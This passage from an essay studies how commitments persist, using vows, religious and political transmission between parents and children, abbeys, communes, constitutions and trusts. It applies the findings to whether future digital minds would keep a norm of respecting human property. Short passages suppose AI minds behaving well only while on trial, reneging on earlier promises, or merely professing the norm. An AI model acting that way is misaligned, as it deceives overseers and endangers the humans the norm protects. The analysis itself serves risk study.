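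One way to estimate C is to compare vow-takers with people who resembled them before the vow. In *Patient Teenagers?*, Janet Rosenbaum (2009) matched 289 American teenagers who had pledged to abstain from sex until marriage with 645 non-pledgers who had been similar on more than a hundred measures, including religiosity and attitudes to sex. Five years later the two groups did not differ in premarital sex, and 82% of the pledgers denied ever having pledged. For this pledge, selection accounts for nearly all of the apparent effect. The pledge was also easy to break, and the teenagers took it while their values were still changing.

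Putting money at stake can help people keep a commitment. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered randomly chosen smokers in the Philippines an account whose balance went to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who refused it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and a difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it raised their chance of quitting by about 27 percentage points. Because the offers were random, the result cannot be due to more motivated smokers choosing the account.

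The evidence from divorce law is less clear. *Did Unilateral Divorce Laws Raise Divorce Rates?* (Justin Wolfers, 2006) studied American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Divorces rose sharply, but most of the rise disappeared within about a decade. Some couples may have divorced sooner than they otherwise would have.

Laboratory evidence suggests that promises influence people even when there is no penalty for breaking them. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Christoph Vanberg (2008) let pairs of strangers exchange messages before one of them decided whether to act generously towards the other. He then gave some deciders a new partner, who was not told of the switch and had often received a promise from someone else. Deciders were more generous to people they had made a promise to than to people who had received the same promise from someone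 else, although both groups expected equal generosity. But an hour-long game cannot show how long this effect lasts, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to lifelong vows.

For the protective norm, the parts of V - N would have to come from different sources. An operator could supply selection by copying only the minds that kept the norm through a trial, as long as they weren't behaving well just because they knew they were on trial. A penalty for abandoning the norm requires someone who can still impose it on minds that may outnumber and outthink their overseers. The effect of the promise itself depends on whether a digital mind cares that it promised.

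### Parfit's nobleman

The evidence so far on whether people keep their vows does not settle whether they still ought to once their values have changed. Derek Parfit raised that question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the story of a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

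Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse her husband's request, even though the person who received a promise can ordinarily release the one who made it. On Parfit's account, a person's survival over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting desires, which can weaken. If few of them link the middle-aged landowner to the young socialist, she may feel that the man who received her promise is no longer there to release her, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the man she married.

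Parfit does not hold that people must always obey their earlier wishes. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A child who wants an ice cream tomorrow, for example, wants it only if she still wants it then. Parfit's example of an unconditional desire is someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. He asks whether that person has any reason to write poems after losing all interest in poetry. The nobleman's ideal is also unconditional, because he thinks the peasants should have the land whatever he later comes to feel. Most vows are unconditional too, since people who expected always to want the same thing would have little need to bind themselves.

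Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), answers that the young nobleman has not committed himself. In her view, committing to a course means choosing it for reasons that one's later self can share and act on. The nobleman instead predicts what his later self will do and arranges to prevent it, as he might with an opponent. Susan Wolf, in *Self-Interest and Interest in Selves* (1986), objects to letting psychological connections decide whom we should care about. She argues that much of what makes life good, including long marriages, depends on caring about whole people who change. Her argument gives the wife a reason to listen to the man she lives with, who is as much her husband as the young man was.

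Parfit's premise can also count against the young man. In the 1980s the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser applied it to advance directives, in which people instruct doctors how to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. She argued that if dementia has cut most of the connections between a patient and the person who signed, the signer has less authority over the patient. By the same reasoning, if the older nobleman is nearly a different person, the younger one needs some justification for giving away land that will belong to the older man. He could appeal to the peasants' claim to it, but that claim would hold whether or not he had made his wife promise anything.

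The wife is like a superior who hears requests for dispensation from a vow, except that the young man has asked her to decide every case in advance. Dispensation respects both the earlier and the later self, because it can release a person from a vow, but only for serious reasons. That seems to me the better model for most vows, though it depends on a judge whose values have not drifted along with those of the person asking.

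The protective norm differs from the nobleman's arrangement because the people who received the promise are still there. If digital minds promise to respect humans' property, those humans can refuse to release them from the promise. Parfit notes that the identities of both the maker and the receiver matter in any promise. The receiver can allow for changes in themselves by asking for a promise to "you, and all your later selves". Change in the maker is harder to guard against, because weaker connections to an earlier self may reduce the maker's responsibility for what that self promised. A much altered digital mind could therefore argue that it never made the promise, and a newly trained edition could argue this more plausibly.

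## How much passes from parents to children

Children have not made their parents' promises, so parents who want a child to share a commitment have to raise the child to share it. The makers of a new edition of a digital mind face much the same task. Religion offers the most evidence on how often parents succeed. It also suits the question because, as Storm and Voas point out, religious parents usually want their children to resemble them in religion but hope they will be healthier and better educated.

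### Half of parental religion in Britain

Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, tested a popular claim that Britons had stopped going to church but still believed. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same households every year from 1991, and the British Social Attitudes surveys, which question a new sample each time. The Household Panel interviews every adult in a home, so parents and their grown-up children answer for themselves.

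Voas and Crockett found that belief had declined as fast as churchgoing and religious affiliation, and that fewer people believed than claimed to belong to a religion. They attributed the decline to each generation starting out less religious than the one before, rather than to people losing their religion as they aged or to events that affected everyone at once. Religious parents passed on only about half of their religiosity, while parents without religion almost always raised children without it. Two religious parents had roughly an even chance of raising a religious child, and one religious parent had about half that chance.

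A retention rate of 50% per 30-year generation means a half-life of 30 years, or a loss of about 2.3% a year. According to Voas, most of the loss happens as children become adults, after which a generation's average religiosity is fairly stable. *The Sociology of Late Secularization* cites later work by Crockett and Voas, which found that British churchgoing had declined almost exactly as it would if each generation were half as religious as the last.

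The recruitment formula gives the level at which such a decline would stop. With a retention rate a of 0.5 and an assumed recruitment rate b of 0.05, a population that starts 80% religious falls to 41% after one generation and 23% after two, and eventually settles near 9%. Without recruits, it would fall to 40%, then 20%, and keep halving each generation.

The assumed 5% may be too low. Lesage, Starr and Miner (2025), in *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, report that 13% of British adults who grew up without a religion now identify with one. Their other British figures imply that about 64% of people who grew up in a religion still have one. If both rates held across generations, the share of people with a religion would settle at about 27%. These rates measure only whether people identify with a religion.

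People who join a religion may also choose a different branch of it from the one others have left. A study covered by Church Times (2025) found that Christianity was the faith Britons most often left and most often joined, but that new Christians were more likely to call themselves "other" Christian than Anglican, Catholic or Pentecostal. The number of Christians could therefore stay steady while the older churches kept shrinking.

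### Parents and surroundings

Storm and Voas asked whether parents matter more in religious countries. Their survey data cover nearly 60,000 people, who reported how often they attended services and how often their parents had done so when they were children. About 47% attended less often than their parents and 22% more often. Most of the decline came from many people being slightly less religious than their parents, and few families abandoned religion in one step. The relationship was close to a straight line:

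child's attendance = c + s × parents' attendance.

The slope s measures how much difference parents make, and c reflects how religious the surroundings are. Across the whole sample, s was about one half, which Storm and Voas interpret as parents and national culture having almost equal influence. The slope was no steeper in religious countries. Americans attended religious services more often than Britons with equally observant parents, and the gap was almost the same whether the parents never went (1.64 points on a ten-point scale) or went weekly (1.62 points).

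The recruitment formula can be rewritten in the same form, as p' = b + (a - b)p, a line with slope a - b and intercept b. Parents can therefore have equal influence in two countries while one keeps far more of its religion, because outsiders and lapsed families there keep adopting it from other people.

Each person in these data reported on both generations, so if people remember their parents as more like themselves than they really were, the slope is too steep. Storm and Voas reply that people are unlikely to forget something as regular as a parent's churchgoing, and that anyone who exaggerates probably does so for both generations.

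Differences between countries are far larger than any in the British record. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* (2025) combines surveys from 117 countries and territories. Among adults aged 18 to 54, 99% of those raised Hindu or Muslim still identify with that religion, compared with 83% of those raised Christian and 78% of those raised Buddhist. Lesage and colleagues compared the same religions in different places. The loss rates below again assume one 30-year handover.

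| Grew up as | Country | Still identify that way | Yearly loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | India | 99% | 0.03% |
| Hindu | Sri Lanka | 89% | 0.4% |
| Hindu | United States | 82% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | India | 99% | 0.03% |
| Muslim | Ghana | 91% | 0.3% |
| Muslim | United States | 77% | 0.9% |
| Buddhist | Thailand | 98% | 0.07% |
| Buddhist | Japan | 55% | 2.0% |
| Buddhist | South Korea | 39% | 3.1% |

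At the rate seen in India, the Hindu label would have a half-life of about 2,000 years, compared with about 105 years at the rate for Americans who grew up Hindu. The gap is probably so large because a child in India grows up among Hindu relatives, neighbours, festivals and possible spouses, and so has fewer occasions to think of leaving. Hindu parents in India are unlikely to be that much better at teaching their religion than Hindu parents in the United States.

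The comparison is imperfect, because migrants differ from those who stay behind and many American Hindus grew up in India. Being in a minority does not explain the gap. Muslims are 11% of adults in India and Hindus are 9% in Bangladesh, yet 99% of both groups keep their religious identity. In such countries, religion often marks a community that people are born into, whose members marry each other and sometimes have their own family law. People who lose their faith still belong to that community.

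Changing religion is also more common in more developed countries. In the 51 places that score highest on the United Nations index of income, education and life expectancy, a median of 18% of adults under 55 had changed religion. In the 16 that score lowest, the median was 3%. But few people switch in Thailand, Cambodia and many Muslim-majority countries, which vary in their level of development. Some countries also penalize leaving Islam for another religion, including Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia, according to Pew Research Center.

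A 99% retention rate may therefore be weak evidence of conviction. Where leaving a religion is a crime or a family scandal, people who have privately stopped believing have good reason to tell an interviewer that they still belong. In Tunisia, nearly all adults were raised Muslim and still identify as Muslim, so there are almost no other families to compare with. Likewise, if nearly every edition kept the protective norm, that alone would not show whether each had learned it from its predecessor, absorbed it from its surroundings, or merely professed it.

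### Which political views children take up

Most religions have settled names and rituals, which make them easier to pass on. Political views vary more in this respect. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (2001), in *Politics Across Generations*, used a study that began with 1,669 American high-school seniors in 1965. Interviewers questioned the students' parents separately. They interviewed both generations again in 1973 and 1982, and the former students once more in 1997, when they were about 50. The analysis covers 636 parent-child pairs.

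The table gives the slope linking the child's position at each age to the parent's position in 1965, with every scale running from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 would mean that children of parents at opposite ends of a scale were, on average, at opposite ends too. A slope of 0 would mean that the parent's position did not help predict the child's.

| Trait | Child at 18 | At 26 | At 35 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
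| Presidential vote | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Party identification | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Church attendance | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| View of the Bible | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Trust in government | 0.18 | -0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Business against unions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Children most often adopted their parents' views on concrete, emotional subjects that came up repeatedly, such as political parties. Parents hardly passed on general attitudes, such as trust in government. Jennings and colleagues note that survey error makes all these figures too low. When they corrected for it, parent-child similarity on racial attitudes rose to about the level for party and religion.

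Children resemble their parents less over time, and the resemblance fades fastest in the first years after they leave home. The slope relating children's party identification to their parents' fell by about 7% a year between 18 and 26, and by little more than 1% a year over the next 24 years. Researchers who test children still living with their parents will therefore overstate how much passes on. Children who agreed with their parents at 18 also kept their own views better. Their party identification at 18 correlated at 0.55 with their identification at 26, compared with 0.32 for those who disagreed. At 50, 62% of those who agreed and 40% of those who disagreed had the same party preference as at 18.

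Parents who kept the same view for years passed it on far more often. On whether public schools should open with a prayer, the slope was 0.59 for the most consistent parents and -0.09 for the least consistent. Among the next generation of teenagers and young adults, surveyed in 1997, the slope for party identification was 0.75 in the most politically active homes and 0.06 in the least active. Storm and Voas, by contrast, found that parents for whom religion mattered more were no better at transmitting it. But they measured how often parents attended religious services in one period, which doesn't show consistency, since a parent who rarely goes can be as consistent as one who goes every week.

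Talking about politics at home does not always help parents pass on their views. In 1965, children from politically active homes were less likely than others to share their parents' view of school integration. The slope relating children's views to their parents' was 0.24 in these homes and 0.52 in others. Many of these parents opposed federal action to integrate schools, while their children were following the civil rights movement. Teaching a digital mind's successor to think hard about a subject may also expose it to arguments against the view it was meant to inherit.

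### Perceiving a view and adopting it

These studies all count a child who agrees with a parent as a successful transmission. *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification* (Ojeda and Hatemi, 2015) argues that agreement can arise without any transmission. A boy might wrongly believe his Republican parents are Democrats and become a Republican to spite them. A parent-child correlation would still count him as having inherited their politics.

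They argue that real transmission requires a child to first perceive the parent's view correctly and then adopt it. They tested this on two American surveys in which parents reported their party, and children reported their own party and what they thought their parents' was. The 1988 survey included 4,963 mother-child pairs, and the one from 2006 and 2008 had 2,048.

| Mother-child pairs | 1988 | 2006-08 |
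|---|---|---|
| Perceived correctly and adopted | 46.5% | 48.8% |
| Perceived correctly and rejected | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Perceived wrongly and adopted the mistaken version | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Perceived wrongly and rejected the mistaken version | 11.7% | 13.0% |

More than half of the children misperceived or rejected their mother's party, and the result for fathers was similar. The ordinary correlation between mothers' and children's parties was 0.39 in the first survey and 0.46 in the second, similar to the figures that earlier researchers had taken as proof of successful teaching.

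In the earlier survey, about 70% of children perceived their mother's party correctly, and 67% of those adopted it, so the overall rate was 0.70 × 0.67, or 47%. If every child had known its mother's party, the rate would have risen only to about 67%, assuming the newly informed children adopted her party as often as the others did. Children who were wrong about their mother's party adopted the one they attributed to her 61% of the time, nearly as often as children who were right, so they seem to have followed the party they believed was hers.

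Survey noise probably accounts for some of these failures, and chance for some of the matches, but the distinction between perceiving and adopting is still useful. Ojeda and Hatemi expected conversation to help children perceive their parents' values and a warm relationship to help children adopt them, so explaining a value more clearly may not help a child who already understands it but hasn't adopted it.

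A trained successor could also fail to perceive the protective norm correctly or fail to adopt it. Asking it to describe the norm would test only its perception. Its adoption of the norm could be tested only in cases where it would gain by breaking it.

### How much of the resemblance is genetic

Most children share genes with the parents who raise them. If genes affect how religious or conservative people become, children would somewhat resemble their parents even if no parent taught anything, and a slope of one half would overstate the effect of upbringing.

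Twin studies try to separate the two. Identical twins share all their genes, fraternal twins share on average half of the genes on which people differ, and both kinds usually grow up together. If g is the part of the variation in a trait that comes from genes and u the part from shared upbringing, the expected correlation is g + u for identical twins and g/2 + u for fraternal twins. Solving for the two unknowns gives

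g = 2(r_identical - r_fraternal)

u = 2 r_fraternal - r_identical.

Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, asked adult male twins how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for about 12% of the variation in the childhood ratings, and shared upbringing for 56%. In the adult ratings, genes accounted for 44% and shared upbringing for 18%. The rest of the variation comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error. These results fit the fading in the American panel, since people seem to move away from their parents' example once they can choose their own surroundings.

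In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in a general index of conservatism but only about 14% of the variation in party identification. They attributed about 41% of the variation in party identification to shared upbringing. Genes may dispose someone towards tradition or authority, but children have to learn about political parties from other people.

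Twin estimates depend on the assumption that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the trait. Critics doubt this, and if they are right, the estimates of the genetic share are too high. Adoption studies avoid the assumption because adoptive parents raise their children but do not pass genes on to them. Willoughby and colleagues (2021) compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were on average over 30. They found evidence of both genetic and non-genetic transmission for most of the seven attitudes they studied. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effects of the parental home were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

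The objection therefore reduces the role of teaching without removing it. Genes also can't explain the largest differences in retention, since Indian and American Hindus have much the same ancestry and Britain lost half of its parents' religion within a generation. Storm and Voas also note a finding from behavioural genetics that much of the variation in complex traits comes from neither genes nor the family home.

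Human retention rates reflect genes as well as teaching, which matters when applying them to digital minds. A successor that starts from its predecessor's design and stored parameters may inherit dispositions in a comparable way. A successor built on a new design would have only the teaching, so the human rates would overstate how well it keeps its predecessor's values.

### Strict communities

Some religious minorities keep most of their children even in rich countries where anyone may leave. The best-documented case is the Amish, a Christian group in North America known for refusing cars and much other modern technology. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that about 85% or more of Amish children join the church as adults. That is a loss rate of about 0.5% a year and a half-life of about 128 years. Joining is a far harder test than keeping a religious label, because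 members must dress, travel and work as the church requires. With six children per couple, 85% retention would multiply the community about two and a half times each generation. The Amish have grown from some 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 now.

Amish children speak a German dialect at home and usually attend Amish schools, which end at the eighth grade, as the United States Supreme Court allowed in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* in 1972. Travelling by horse and buggy keeps relatives and workplaces close. Teenagers have more freedom from about 16, and most decide on baptism in their late teens or early twenties. The church shuns people who leave after baptism but not those who never join, so someone with doubts has a strong reason to leave before being baptized. As with temporary vows, this means that many of those who leave do so before making the promise. In Ohio's largest settlement, the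 strictest Amish groups have kept well over 90% of their young people, while the more permissive New Order has kept nearer 60%.

Hutterites live in farming colonies of roughly a hundred people on the northern plains of the United States and Canada and hold all property in common. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer traced their growth from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. The population grew more than 4% a year, so very few people can have left, even though families averaged about ten children. People who leave take almost nothing with them. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada held that men expelled from a colony for joining another church had no claim to a share of its assets. Sociologists reported more departures by the 1980s, some of them to evangelical churches.

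Israeli estimates suggest that very roughly 10% to 15% of people who grow up ultra-Orthodox leave that way of life. Ultra-Orthodox Jews run their own schools, where boys may learn little mathematics or English, and families arrange introductions for marriage. A son or daughter who leaves may struggle to find work and can damage the marriage prospects of brothers and sisters. Pew's retention rate of 99% or higher for Jews in Israel doesn't reflect these departures, because an ultra-Orthodox man who becomes secular is still a Jew.

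In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that strict rules, such as requiring odd clothing or banning ordinary pleasures, can help a group by putting off people who would enjoy its support without contributing much. Those who stay contribute more, which makes membership more valuable to everyone else. He added that too much strictness can drive out people the group needs. His theory concerns who chooses to belong and leaves open how much the rules change anyone's convictions.

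Not all of these methods could carry over to digital minds. An operator could control what a new edition encounters while it learns, as Amish schools do, but with far more precision. However, minds that run factories and government offices would be hard to isolate, and the threat of losing family or property would work only on a mind that cared about losing them.

The same tradition can also keep a much larger share of its children at one time than at another. When Pew surveyed American Jews in 2013, only 22% of those aged 65 or over who had grown up Orthodox were still Orthodox, compared with 83% of those under 30. Some of the younger group may yet leave. The older group grew up before full-time Jewish day schools became common in the United States, and many of them came from immigrant families that were Orthodox mainly by habit.

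## How long institutions keep to their founders' rules

Parents have to win over each child, and a family that loses a commitment usually has nobody to restore it. An institution can write down its rules, and because it replaces its members a few at a time, older members can teach those rules to newcomers. The protective norm would depend partly on an institution, because some organisation has to train and run the digital minds.

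### Benedictine abbeys

In sixth-century Italy, Benedict of Nursia wrote a rule for monks that covers prayer, work, obedience to an abbot and the sharing of all property. Benedictine monks still follow it. Because each abbey governs itself, the order's history amounts to many separate attempts to keep one founder's rules.

Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, collected dates for every Benedictine abbey of monks that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys lasted 604 years on average. The researchers then ignored the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life was still forming, and temporary closures, since a community can survive for years in exile. They also counted an abbey as two foundations if it closed completely and later reopened. With these corrections, there were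 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

| What happened to the foundation | Number | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 |
| Closed by outside forces, such as the Reformation or state seizure | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Failed through mismanagement (poor discipline, debt, too few recruits) | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church, whose clergy could own property | 11 | 313 |
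| Lost control of its affairs, for example in a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

Outside forces ended 53% of the foundations, and 4% closed voluntarily. Internal failure, which covers the last three rows, ended a little over 26%. The other 17% are still open.

To get a yearly rate, we can divide the internal failures by the total number of years in which the abbeys were open:

150 foundations × 463 years = 69,450 abbey-years

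40 failures / 69,450 abbey-years = 0.058% a year.

The half-life is about 1,200 years, which is equivalent to a loss of about 0.06% a year. This is far below the 0.25% to 0.3% of members who leave Catholic religious orders each year, because an abbey can lose monks indefinitely if it keeps recruiting.

The calculation assumes that the chance of internal failure is the same every year and for every abbey, which is not quite true. About 28 of the 40 failures fell between 1400 and 1600, when the rate must have been at least twice the long-run average. Internal problems have closed no abbey since 1862, which Rost and colleagues take as a sign that the abbeys had learned to govern themselves well. But the 25 survivors have accumulated only about 2,800 abbey-years since then. At the average rate, one would expect one or two failures in that time, so it is not surprising that there were none.

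The calculation also assumes that outside forces were as likely to close healthy abbeys as unhealthy ones. Rost and colleagues concede that excessive wealth or a bad reputation may have turned opinion against the monasteries. Some cases are hard to classify. The monks of Kastl, for example, gave up their abbey voluntarily in 1563, but only after a period of mismanagement. If the six voluntary closures count as internal failures, the rate rises to 0.066%.

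Closures by outside forces may be more relevant to the protective norm than closures for internal reasons. The abbeys owned a great deal of land and could not defend it by force, so they relied on rulers to respect their property. Humans would be in much the same position among digital minds. Outside forces closed abbeys at an average rate of 0.11% a year, but about 55 of the 79 closures came between 1802 and 1806, when German rulers seized church lands, partly as compensation for territory they had lost to France. Those rulers closed about four in five of the abbeys open in 1801. Someone in 1800 could not have predicted this from the yearly closure rate over the previous eight centuries.

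### Whether the abbeys kept the Rule

Rost and colleagues attribute the abbeys' long lives to how they were governed. A candidate lives with the monks for a few months, then goes through the usual novitiate and temporary vows before the community decides whether to admit him for life. The Rule, the Bible and the traditions of the house give members a common standard for settling disputes. Full members elect the abbot and vote on important business, which matters more in an institution that people rarely leave. Every four or five years, delegates from the regional association of abbeys conduct a "visitation", inspecting the finances, interviewing monks and asking about discipline and the abuse of authority.

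These explanations are plausible, but the study has no comparison group of similar abbeys that lacked such arrangements. The closest it comes is a list of 17 former abbeys that became collegiate churches. Their clergy had given up common ownership and much of monastic life, yet the churches lasted another 340 years on average, and many closed in the same upheavals that ended the abbeys. Land and a respected place in medieval society may therefore explain much of the longevity that Rost and colleagues attribute to good governance.

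An abbey can also survive without keeping its Rule. *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010) examines the abbots of Engelberg, a Swiss abbey that dates from 1120 and is still open. In the fifteenth century, Abbot Johannes Kummer lived lavishly at the abbey's expense. Johann Strin, abbot from 1442 to 1450, squandered its fortune and spent more time with women in Lucerne than with his monks. In 1488, under the lazy and careless Ulrich Stalder, the people of the valley revolted against the abbey. The larger study nevertheless counts Engelberg as successful for all of its 907 years.

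Inauen and colleagues nevertheless see Engelberg as evidence that the system corrects itself. The abbey's good abbots served for 19.4 years on average and its poor ones for 7.5, although the monks elected abbots for life. Outsiders had interfered in the election of 67% of the poor abbots but only 11% of the good ones. The difference in tenure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Inauen and colleagues rated the abbots by the words historians used to describe them, and historians may think worse of a man whose monks forced him out. The difference in outside interference is harder to dismiss, though outsiders may have interfered mainly when the abbey was already in trouble.

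Observance slipped often enough across the order that reformers repeatedly tried to restore it. Hirsau, in the Black Forest, turned into a collegiate church around 1000, became an abbey again in 1065 and then led a reform movement that spread to many other houses. Later movements began at Melk in Austria in 1418 and at Bursfelde in northern Germany in the 1440s. Reformers could appeal to a text that every house still possessed, even if they read parts of it differently from Benedict's first monks.

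The rate of 0.058% therefore measures the loss of institutions, not of commitment to the Rule. The 11 abbeys that became collegiate churches are the clearest cases of openly giving up the Rule, and they imply a rate of only 0.016% a year. Neither figure reflects periods of neglect like Engelberg's. To estimate how well monks kept the Rule, a historian would need evidence from regular intervals of how they lived. Old visitation reports might provide that for some houses, but a list of opening and closing dates cannot.

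### Communes and costly rules

Most communities founded on shared rules last far less time than an abbey. The United States has had hundreds of communes, whose members live together in pursuit of a common ideal, and many broke up within a few years. Researchers have used them to study which kinds of rules help a group last.

Religious communes have generally lasted longer than secular ones. Richard Sosis's *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000) compared 88 religious and 112 secular American communes from a catalogue by the historian Yaacov Oved. The secular communes were up to four times as likely to dissolve in any given year. An earlier study by Stephan and Stephan, described in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006), covered 143 communes active between 1776 and 1900. It found that 63% of the religious communes and 17% of the secular ones survived for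 ten years, which implies loss rates of 4.6% and 17.7% a year.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) examined whether the demands communes made of their members explained how long the communes lasted, using records of rituals and restrictions in 83 nineteenth-century communes. Some required members to give up alcohol or their possessions, wear a uniform, or limit contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

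Sosis and Bressler were testing a theory that resembles Iannaccone's argument about strict churches but treats strict demands as signals. Members who give up alcohol and property for years show one another that they can be trusted to share the work. The theory does not explain why secular communes gained nothing from such demands. One possible reason is that, as the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge point out, members of religious communes expect their main reward in the afterlife, so disappointment in this life gives them less reason to leave. Members of a secular commune expect its rules to make life better now, and can see whether they do. If digital minds kept the protective norm only because it was useful to them, they could likewise check whether it still was.

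Long life may also lead to costly rules, because a commune that lasts eighty years has more time to adopt them than one that lasts three. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected that *Commitment and Community* (1972), Rosabeth Moss Kanter's influential study of thirty nineteenth-century communes, treated a commune that had required celibacy at any time as if it had always done so. He also objected that counting a commune's rules does not show how strong each one was.

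Bader and colleagues followed 454 modern communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they allowed for other differences. Larger communes, older ones and those that owned their land were more likely to last. The result does not overturn the nineteenth-century findings, because the study covers only five years and draws on a directory that leaves out some of the most durable religious communities, such as traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies.

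Some scholars object to using longevity as a measure of success. Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, note that Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, a threshold that other scholars have called arbitrary. They argue that a community succeeds when it does what its members set out to do. They surveyed 215 existing communities and asked how well each one's way of making decisions worked. Whether a community used consensus, voting or another decision-making structure predicted the answers better than any other factor they tested. Usually only one person answered for each community, though, and that person may have been more content than other members.

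The size or age of an organisation can be a misleading guide to how well its founder's rules have lasted, as the Oneida Community and the Shakers show. The Oneida Community in New York practised common property and group marriage. It had given up both by the time it became a joint-stock company in 1881, and the company went on making silverware for more than a century. The Shakers have kept their rule of celibacy since the eighteenth century but now have only a handful of members.

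### National constitutions

Founders of states also try to bind people they will never meet. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) estimates, from constitutions written since 1789, that half are likely to end by age 18 and that 19% remain at 50. About 7% last less than two years. If constitutions ended at a constant rate, a half-life of 18 years would mean losing 3.8% a year and leave about 15% at 50. The higher estimate of 19% implies that a constitution's yearly risk of ending falls slightly as it ages.

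Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer when their drafters include more of the country's political groups, write in more detail and make amendment reasonably easy. Easy amendment helps by letting later generations change what the constitution requires, so a constitution may survive because they changed or removed a clause its founders cared about.

A constitution's principles can also outlast it. France has replaced its constitution many times, but the current one, from 1958, reaffirms the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press. By contrast, it remained in force for 41 years, more than twice the typical lifespan of a constitution, while the state imprisoned people for what they said and wrote.

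The loss rates for abbeys, communes and constitutions differ enormously, and none of them directly measures whether people followed the rules.

| Institution | What counts as its end | Yearly loss rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedictine abbey | Internal failure | 0.058% | 1,200 years |
| Benedictine abbey | Any closure | 0.18% | 385 years |
| National constitution | Replacement or collapse | 3.8% | 18 years |
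| Religious commune, 1776–1900 | Breaking up | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Secular commune, 1776–1900 | Breaking up | 17.7% | 4 years |

### Donors' wishes

Courts enforce the terms of a charitable trust after the donor dies. Under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", a court may alter terms that have become impossible or impractical to carry out. The court's role is similar to that of a religious superior who considers requests for release from a vow, except that the person who made the commitment is usually dead.

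Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He wanted the cities to lend the money to young married craftsmen at 5% interest and to let the funds grow for 200 years. When the trusts ended in 1990, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. By then they had stopped serving much of Franklin's purpose, because the loans to craftsmen had dwindled in the nineteenth century as fewer people qualified or applied.

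Other donors' conditions lasted until someone challenged them in court. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found a school for poor white orphan boys. The school first admitted Black pupils 137 years after his death, in 1968, following more than a decade of litigation. It first admitted girls in 1984. Albert Barnes set up an art foundation near Philadelphia in 1922 and required that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them. Eighty-two years later, in 2004, a judge allowed the trustees to move the collection into the city because the foundation was short of money.

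Few people now regret the end of Girard's racial condition, but it still counts as drift by the definition used, because Girard did not intend the change. A tradition that keeps all its founder's rules will keep the bad ones too, which is a reason to be careful about treating a low loss rate as an achievement in itself.

Nobody seems to have counted how often donors' conditions fail across all trusts, so these cases cannot give us a loss rate to compare with the others.

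### Failures missing from the records

Survivorship bias arises when researchers study only the cases that lasted long enough for them to notice. A traveller in Switzerland today can visit Disentis, an abbey that monks have occupied since about 750. The same traveller is unlikely to have heard of Staffelsee in Bavaria, which ceased to be an abbey in 810 after about 72 years. Someone who judged abbeys by the old ones still standing would greatly overestimate an abbey's chance of surviving.

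Rost and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by including closed abbeys as well as open ones. But they start counting in the year 1000, which brings some of it back by excluding 14 abbeys that had all closed by 1027. Those abbeys lasted 171 years on average and at most 277. Counting all 14 as internal failures would give 54 failures in about 71,800 abbey-years and raise the yearly rate from 0.058% to 0.075%. That is probably too high, since at least one of the 14 fell to Hungarian raiders. The study also covers only self-governing abbeys, so it misses any small community that broke up before becoming one.

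Inauen and colleagues compare the abbeys with American companies on the stock market between 1978 and 2004, half of which were less than 23 years old. This comparison exaggerates the abbeys' advantage because it uses the full lifespans of most abbeys but only the ages so far of many companies.

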